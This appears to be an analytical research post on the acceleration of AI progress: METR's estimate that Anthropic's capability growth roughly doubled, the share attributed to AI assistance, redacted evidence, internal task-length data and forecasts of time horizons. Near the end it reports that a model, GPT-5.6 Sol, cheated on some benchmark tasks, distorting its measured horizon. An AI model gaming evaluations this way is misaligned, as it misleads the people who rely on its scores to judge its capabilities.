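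METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x.

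### A second speed-up

Progress was already fast during that baseline period. Epoch AI dates the 90% rise in the public index's growth rate to April 2024, a month after METR's baseline begins. The speed-up METR found therefore came on top of an earlier one, so it can't explain why horizons began to grow about 10x a year in 2024.

AI help is also an unlikely cause of the first speed-up, given METR's account of the timing. METR believes that other causes probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. If AI was not yet clearly the main cause in late 2025, the much weaker models of 2024 probably contributed even less.

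A second speed-up of this size would multiply the slope by 1.9, raising task-length growth from 10x a year to about 80x (10^1.9). METR's November trend for released models was still about 10x a year, but it was fitted to all models since 2024, so it responds slowly to a change in the last twelve months.

Some of the most important evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7x in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9x because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

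The fitted slope rose when later models were added, which favours a lasting change in Anthropic's rate of progress over a single jump with its Mythos model. If progress had otherwise stayed the same, the later models should have pulled the slope back towards the old rate. With public models alone, as thezvi points out, one could argue for a single jump. The case for a lasting change relies on a handful of models trained over about four months, and the public can't check their scores.

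The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Under different analysis choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

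Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record to the company catching up with its competitors and passing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score among other companies rises by 15 points a year. A company that starts the year five points behind that score and ends it five points ahead gains 25 points, or 1.7 times as much, even though the other companies haven't sped up. The 1.4x result suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation, but also that 1.9x is probably too high for the industry.

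METR listed other reasons why its estimate could be too high. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more research tasks.

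### How much of it came from AI

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this a guess and considered it substantially uncertain. METR did not base the estimate on a controlled comparison, such as one between similar research teams working with and without AI.

The reasoning METR has made public is mostly by elimination. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it thinks hiring, new data or a breakthrough could not explain why the acceleration has lasted. That leaves help from AI as the main explanation. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

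Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9 times that rate. If the 80% refers to this increase, AI would account for 0.72 of it and other causes for 0.18, so Anthropic without AI help would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The staff surveys don't give a precise figure. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's pace. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

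A simple model of research shows how far the polls are from the benchmark result. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI, and R&D compute is the computing used to test ideas. If labour became 12 times as productive and R&D compute grew as before, progress would be 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), but METR's index shows only 1.9x. To produce METR's 80% share, labour would need to be about 2.7 times as productive. The polls therefore probably overstate how much AI had increased Anthropic's total research labour, unless some bottleneck stopped the company from using the extra labour.

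Tadepalli argues that researchers who produce more ideas need more computing to test them, so a company whose staff become more productive has a strong reason to expand R&D compute in proportion. If AI makes labour 1.9 times as productive and Anthropic also raises R&D compute 1.9-fold above its previous path, progress is 1.9 times as fast, which matches METR's figure. The labour gain alone would make progress 1.42 times as fast (1.9^0.55). That is 47% of the extra growth, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

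METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can spend more on experiments without using more compute to train its final models. However, Tadepalli infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives, and there are no public figures for the company's R&D compute. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't determine how much of the gain came from AI.

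Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more R&D compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for the whole gain. But separating the effect of compute from that of researchers' productivity matters for predicting future growth, because only the productivity gain could be a lasting driver. AI plausibly accounts for most of the gain, but 80% is one group's estimate, and the true share could well be below half.

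### Redactions and Anthropic's response

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

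According to thezvi, METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. The missing material includes its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check why METR found no strong evidence of limits on algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that finding, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detail.

The redacted evidence might not be conclusive even if Anthropic published it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed about some points, but that the group as a whole believed the rate of improvement had doubled.

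METR also compared a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

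METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

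The 1.97x figure and METR's later 1.9x figure support each other only modestly. Both came from Anthropic's internal records, so a problem in those records could affect both.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in a post on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety policy.

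Naam calls the redactions irresponsible because Anthropic claims to be near the point where AI doubles its pace of progress, but withholds the best evidence for it. McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but it doesn't apply equally to all the data. Cunningham and his co-authors, whose model of AI research appears below, ask companies for summary figures such as R&D spending by type of input and the share of technical advances that AI produced. These figures would make the 80% estimate much easier to test and reveal less than details of the methods.

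### Task lengths in OpenAI's and Google's own work

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates by task length for its internal research. It updated them in November with a longer series and a revised method. Google published a similar chart, for a single period, when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam argues that these records show how far benchmarks are from real work.

Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long in the OpenAI data and nine minutes long in the Google data. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for unclear or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He compares both figures with horizons estimated from ECI scores, which equal his figures multiplied by the gaps he reports.

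| Company | 80% length on internal work | Naam's gap | Implied benchmark horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes, adjusted | 33x | 8.8 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41x | 6.2 hours |

Naam is right to use the same success rate for the companies' figures and the benchmark horizons. His benchmark horizons are less reliable, because they come from the rule of thumb that converts ECI points into task length, not from METR's measurements. Both exceed the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on his METR chart. Comparing the companies' figures with those four hours instead gives gaps of 15x for OpenAI and 27x for Google. These gaps are probably too large, because Mythos Preview was an early 2026 model and the companies' newer models probably have longer horizons.

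The human times may differ too. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's times are for their own experts, correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce his gaps from 33x and 41x to about 3x and 4x, or six to seven months of growth at 10x a year. The difference could also be much smaller than tenfold, which would leave most of the gap.

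METR also designs its tasks to be solvable, whereas employees can ask an agent for anything. Even a small share of impossible requests has a large effect on an 80% threshold. If one request in ten is impossible at every length, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β, the steepness of METR's curve, at 0.65, this cuts the measured 80% length by about two-thirds and the 50% length by less than a third. Naam was therefore right to adjust OpenAI's figure, but the result is sensitive to how he did it.

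Naam's claim about growth matters more here than his claim about level. He finds that OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. But four months is a short test, since even at 10x a year the length should have grown only 2.2-fold. With β again at 0.65, success on tasks of a fixed length would have risen from 80% to only 87%. If employees came to trust agents more and gave them harder tasks of the same length, a rise that small could disappear.

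On tasks of two to four hours, by contrast, OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. If β stays constant, METR's formula converts this rise into horizon growth of about 6x a year with β at 1, or about 16x with β at 0.65. The lower value is closer to OpenAI's data, since a curve through success rates of 80% on 16-minute tasks and 46% on tasks of about three hours has a β of roughly 0.65.

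Both trends can be real. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, as METR's horizons suggest happened between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The two OpenAI comparisons also cover different periods, and much of the gain on long tasks could have come before June. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

The internal figures are good evidence that agents are much less reliable on companies' own work than their benchmark horizons suggest, but weak evidence that progress on that work has slowed.

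They are also compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. An agent that fails one time in five on a 16-minute job can still save a researcher time if failures are easy to spot and the agent can try again.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The feedback between better AI and faster AI research could raise growth temporarily, raise it to a steady higher rate or keep accelerating it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derived the condition for continued acceleration and roughly estimated whether AI research met it. Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill work at METR, but the paper was published in September, before METR's Anthropic findings.

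They define self-sustaining acceleration as capabilities that improve ever faster even with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. In simplified notation, the condition is:

r × s × c > 1

Here c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises 1%, and s is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when capability rises 1%. The return to research, r, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises 1%. r accounts for new ideas getting harder to find, and a researcher can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

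Multiplying the three terms gives the size of the gain from each pass around the loop, relative to the gain before it. If the product is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the extra gains shrink toward zero. If the product is above 1, each pass adds more than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the ECI. Given their estimates of the other terms, the loop becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. They concluded that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but added that the gain per point had been rising and that both the data and the model were very uncertain.

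A doubling of Anthropic's pace is compatible with AI feedback that is below the threshold and so can't sustain itself. A gain of 9% is about 0.6 of the 15% threshold, so each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large. An initial improvement of 1% is followed by 0.6%, 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5% including the first. With feedback of that strength, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI feedback, for as long as compute and staff kept growing.

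METR's result doesn't overturn the September conclusion. To show self-sustaining acceleration, METR would have had to find that progress sped up while outside inputs stayed constant, but it ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic was adding computing and people at the usual pace, those additions were still contributing to its progress.

The Slack polls offer a very rough update to the 9% estimate. Research productivity doubles over eight ECI points if it grows 9% per point, and over five if it grows 15%. If Anthropic's index was rising 15 points a year before October 2025, like the public index, and 1.9 times as fast afterwards, gaining eight points after that date would take a little over three months and gaining five would take about two. According to The Indian Express, staff reported twice the productivity gain they had reported "a few months earlier", and a few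 months is closer to the 9% case. But the polls are weak evidence, and the dates are too vague to exclude 15%.

METR did not find major bottlenecks, which makes it more likely that the loop will strengthen. But Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways it could weaken. A shortage of high-quality data, computing for experiments or researchers with good judgement could limit the benefit of better models. AI might also speed up only some parts of research, which would produce what they call a growth spurt.

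Suppose two processes each use half of a developer's computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing needed to 55%, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A second tenfold improvement brings the total gain to only 1.98-fold, and further progress on that process can't take it past 2-fold. To an outside observer, the first stage would look like strong AI-driven acceleration. McCandlish reads METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so a temporary speedup of this kind is a real possibility at Anthropic.

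Better models also create a financial feedback loop, because they earn more revenue, which pays for more computing and data. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue had been growing about 10x a year while OpenAI's grew 3x to 4x. If revenue keeps growing that fast, it could pay for the inputs that a feedback loop below the threshold needs. Cunningham and colleagues left the financial loop out of their calculation because they expected it to work more slowly than the research loop, so their 15% threshold applies only to the research loop.

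## What each explanation predicts and how the predictions have fared

Most of the proposed causes could have produced two years of fast growth, but they differ in what should happen next. Forecasts made before the outcome was known are therefore a useful test. By December 2026, forecasts that the speed-up would soon fade had mostly done badly, though the most specific one was not yet due.

### What a temporary speed-up would look like

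Suppose horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then go back to doubling every 7 months. Two years at the old rate would multiply horizons by 10.8 (3.4 doublings), while two years at the fast rate would multiply them by 116 (6.9 doublings). Horizons would then be about 11 times as long as they would have been without the speed-up. That much growth takes two years at the old rate, so horizons would stay two years ahead of the old trend even after the fast growth ends.

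The table applies this to an invented agent with a horizon of five minutes at the start.

| Time | Old rate throughout | Fast for two years, then old rate | Fast throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| 2 years | 54 min | 9.7 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 3 years | 2.9 hours | 32 hours | 104 hours |
| 4 years | 9.7 hours | 104 hours | 1,120 hours |

A year after the slowdown, the task lengths expected in the temporary and lasting cases differ by a factor of 3.3. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, so one measurement that uncertain couldn't show which case was true.

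The two growth rates give very different dates for month-long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026, and a working month is 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings more. Agents would pass half of METR-style tasks of that length in about 12 months (spring 2027) if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 24 months (spring 2028) if it doubles every 7. Reaching 80% success on them would take 19 or 38 months, starting from the four-hour horizon that Naam gives for the same model.

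### Forecasts that the fast growth would end

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues considered whether training models to act as agents had given a one-time boost. Their comparison of failed runs shows why that was plausible. Of the 31 GPT-4 failures they sampled, 12 came from repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. Once developers have removed most errors of this kind, they can gain little more from removing the rest. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, so agent training still had other errors to fix.

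The paper predicted that agents would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Those dates haven't arrived, but they now look too late, because even the old growth rate would take agents from 16 hours to one month by spring 2028.

A more specific argument, published in 2025 shortly after the release of GPT-5, was that RL was catching up with pretraining in computing use, and that if this effect stopped soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. GPT-5 was already nine or ten months ahead of a line through the leading models up to September 2024, so the argument implied that the lead could grow very little. Measured against the same line, Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly 14 months ahead in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was about 21 months ahead in February 2026, or a year ahead at the bottom of its interval.

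The forecast was therefore wrong about size. RL catch-up could still be the right explanation, since the author had only said what would happen if the catch-up ended soon.

For a few months, the slowdown seemed to have arrived. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which implied a doubling time of about nine months since o3 in April. Some observers concluded that RL had become too expensive to keep growing as before. Five days after OpenAI's release, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which shortened the doubling time since o3 to four and a half months.

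In February 2026 another forecaster accepted the rate of 10x a year but expected growth to slow during 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027. The forecast can't be fully tested until the end of 2027, and it's hard to tell from METR's latest trend whether the slowdown has begun. If models had come out at a steady pace since January 2024 and the doubling time had risen from 3.5 to 7 months in July 2026, a straight line fitted to all of them in November would give a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the doubling time had risen in January 2026 instead, the line would give 4.0 months. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, but its earlier fits ranged from 2.9 to 3.6 months depending on the tasks used, so the November figure doesn't rule out either case.

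Records from within 2026 are a better check. OpenAI estimates that agents' success on its own research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Under METR's formula with β at 1, task-length growth of 3.3x a year would have raised success from 13% to 23%, and growth of 10x a year would have raised it to 36%. This rise and the growth of about 6x a year on tasks of two to four hours are evidence that growth had not fully returned to its old rate by October. But the evidence comes from one company's estimates, and Naam's 80% length for OpenAI grew slowly after June.

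Some forecasters expected the fast rate to continue. A METR researcher wrote in 2025 that future models would probably follow the recent four-month doubling time more closely than the seven-month one, and so far they have.

### Forecasts of task length

In the second half of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI task length to double about every 5.5 months over the next year or two, and thought a somewhat shorter doubling time was pretty likely. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, a 5.5-month doubling time gives about 10 hours for April 2026, but METR measured about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. His forecast looks too slow so far, but it runs into late 2027, and 16 hours is at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

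A reply to Greenblatt predicted faster growth. OpenAI and Google had each won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have 90 minutes per problem on average and needed about five of the six problems for gold. The reply's author inferred that the companies' internal models already had 80% horizons above 90 minutes, and expected public models to get there around the end of the year. A doubling time of 3.45 months gave an 80% horizon of 98 minutes for December 2025.

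Public models missed that target. Opus 4.6 was still at 63 minutes in February, which made the line look too steep. But the same line predicts about three and a half hours for early April, when Mythos Preview reached four, so by then it looked slightly too shallow.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast was the most useful because it gave a range as well as a central estimate. Her median for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, so reaching 24 hours required a doubling every 5.8 months, and reaching 40 required one every 4.4 months. METR's trend since 2024 was faster than both, so she gave growth at that rate less than a 20% chance.

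In March she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. She thought the curve for Opus 4.6 was too noisy to take literally, so she also considered its results on the longest tasks. The task set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months at the recent pace.

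Her new figure is close to what you get by extending the fast trend from Opus 4.6. If the 12-hour horizon of early February doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about 96 hours at the end of December.

The year has not quite ended, and the measurements may never show whether Cotra's January or March estimate was better. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or longer. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The first is below Cotra's January range, the second is above that range, and the third is above her March threshold.

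### Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research

Forecasters also underestimated the effect of AI on research. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026. In spring, Todd put the effect at about 1.2x. He started from Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive, and lowered it because progress also depends on computing power.

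METR's estimates at Anthropic imply that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by October. Even if better-equipped researchers account for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, they would still speed up progress by a factor of about 1.4, which is above Greenblatt's range.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents multiply its labour by 1.67. Under the formula Tadepalli used for research progress, this makes progress 1.3 times as fast. The compute answer gives 1.2 times. The trades are hypothetical, and researchers who have never worked at a smaller company may find them hard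 to judge.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that agents would complete software tasks of several months by late 2026. Naam calculates that this was more than 100 times too long for real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. But thezvi notes that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Agents can apparently speed up research before they can complete very long tasks alone, so a slower rise in time horizons would not prove that AI's contribution to research had stalled.

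The forecasts made after METR's report have not yet resolved. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have moved their forecasts to earlier dates. The chance that a system able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 is, by thezvi's own estimate, less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures holds, Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

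### What each explanation implies

The explanations make different predictions about growth, cost and the kinds of task AI should get better at. Each entry below considers one cause acting alone, although several probably acted together.

| Explanation | Growth from here | AI cost relative to human cost | Hard-to-check tasks | If compute growth slows | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | About 3x a year on better tasks | No particular change | No speed-up | The old 3x rate falls too | Revised tasks changed the doubling time by weeks, and it stayed near three months |
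| RL catch-up | Falls to 3x–4x when RL can't outgrow the training budget | Can stay flat | Lag behind | Falls further, because RL depends on the budget | RL probably close to pretraining in size; no clear slowdown |
| Inference spending | Falls when agents cost as much as people | Rises | Smaller gains where agents can't check their own work | Falls sooner, because running agents needs chips | Record scores cost more, but hourly cost fell from o3 to GPT-5 |
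| Algorithmic efficiency | Stays high while researchers keep finding improvements | Flat or falling | Improve too, if the methods are general | Falls after a delay, because experiments need compute | OpenAI's pretraining improved again in 2026 |
| AI assistance | Stays high or rises | Flat or falling | Lag until AI can help with judgment | Falls less, unless experiments are the bottleneck | Anthropic sped up from October 2025, too late to explain 2024 |

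The artefact explanation has done worst. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, changing the human timings barely moved the doubling time, which would have to nearly double, from 3.6 months to 7, to return to its earlier value. A bias that grows with task length could still account for part of the difference.

Weak results on judgment don't help much in choosing between the other explanations, because RL on checkable tasks and AI assistance both predict that such work will lag, and inference spending does too, to some extent. Rapid improvement on hard-to-check tasks would be more informative, because RL catch-up gives little reason to expect it. Performance on OpenAI's research tasks is still uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

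Cost is the clearest test of the inference explanation, but spending figures alone don't provide that test. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. That is about 2.5 times the daily cost of a programmer at $120 an hour, but the agents were still cheaper than people if they did several days' worth of human work for that amount. Nobody can keep increasing use at that pace, though, because 62% a month compounds to more than 300x a year.

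The predictions in the compute column remain untested because growth in the largest training runs has not yet slowed. However, the February forecaster argued that progress may depend less on compute than the long-run figures suggested, because horizons got about two years ahead of the old trend without faster growth in compute. Researchers found at least one new method that worked using a small part of the training budget, and they could find another.

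### Signs that growth will last

In spring 2026, Todd listed signs that would help show whether Mythos Preview was the start of a lasting acceleration. On Anthropic's index, the model appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Todd thought this was more likely to reflect a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute than a general gain in agent skills or a feedback loop in research. He considered a large compute increase possible because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models.

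Todd first wanted to see the model's 80% horizon, which he expected to be about six hours. It was measured at four hours, still almost four times the value for Opus 4.6. He also wanted to know whether the next one or two major models would be above the trend on the public ECI, which would help distinguish a lasting change of slope from a single jump. Later models' scores on Anthropic's own index have since pointed to a change of slope. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which makes one of Todd's two favoured explanations less likely, but catching up could still explain part of the speed-up.

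Another of his signs was the price of computing, which had normally fallen about 30% a year but rose 30% in the four months before he wrote. Better algorithms would raise the price by making each chip more valuable, but so would a surge in demand for coding agents.

METR's chart could bend upward even if AI research had not sped up. Cotra points out that people can divide a month-long project into parts much more easily than a one-hour task. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents could assign the work and keep records, together they might make steady progress on projects of almost any length. Horizons would then grow extremely fast after a modest gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A commenter on Todd's essay similarly objects that a junior developer who can complete tasks of several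 weeks can't necessarily lead a years-long project.

### When one cause replaces another

A steady trend doesn't show that its original cause is still operating. Suppose that in one year RL multiplies the horizon by five and better pretraining doubles it. The next year, RL only doubles it and pretraining multiplies it by five. Growth is 10x in both years, even though the gains from RL have shrunk.

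Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The company published its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training (lower is better). thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception because of its size. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the score fell a long way by GPT-6.2.

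If that record is right, pretraining started to contribute more just as RL was probably running out of room to grow faster than the rest of training. The February forecaster could then be right about RL but wrong about a slowdown. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the record is a measurement artefact. OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the score. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base is easier to compare because Microsoft used the same test and divided text the same way, but one model from 2026 can't confirm that the years before it were flat.

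The 3.6-month doubling time also supports only limited conclusions, because it is an average over a period in which reasoning models, larger RL runs, better pretraining and AI assistance may each have mattered most at different times.

### Pauses in training

Growth could also slow because developers choose to slow it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after security incidents. If horizons double every 3.6 months of normal work and a developer loses two months of a year to a pause, its horizons grow 6.9x that year instead of 10x. The apparent doubling time is 4.3 months over the full year and 5.4 months over a six-month period that includes the whole pause. Someone fitting a trend to those six months could mistake the pause for the end of the RL boom.

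METR's chart uses release dates, so holding back a finished model has the same effect on it as a cause of the faster growth running out. Dates of internal completion would distinguish the two cases, and so would a longer record. After a pause in releases, growth resumes at its previous rate and progress stays a fixed number of months behind the earlier trend. If a cause has run out, progress falls further and further behind that trend.

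Moving staff to other work can also slow growth. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved into it. OpenAI published its perplexity scores partly as a basis for agreements between developers to limit the pace of progress. Anthropic has also called for slower progress, but it stated in the filing for its public share offering, as quoted by thezvi, that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". If companies do agree on limits in 2027, a return to seven-month doublings that year would not fairly test the RL catch-up forecast.
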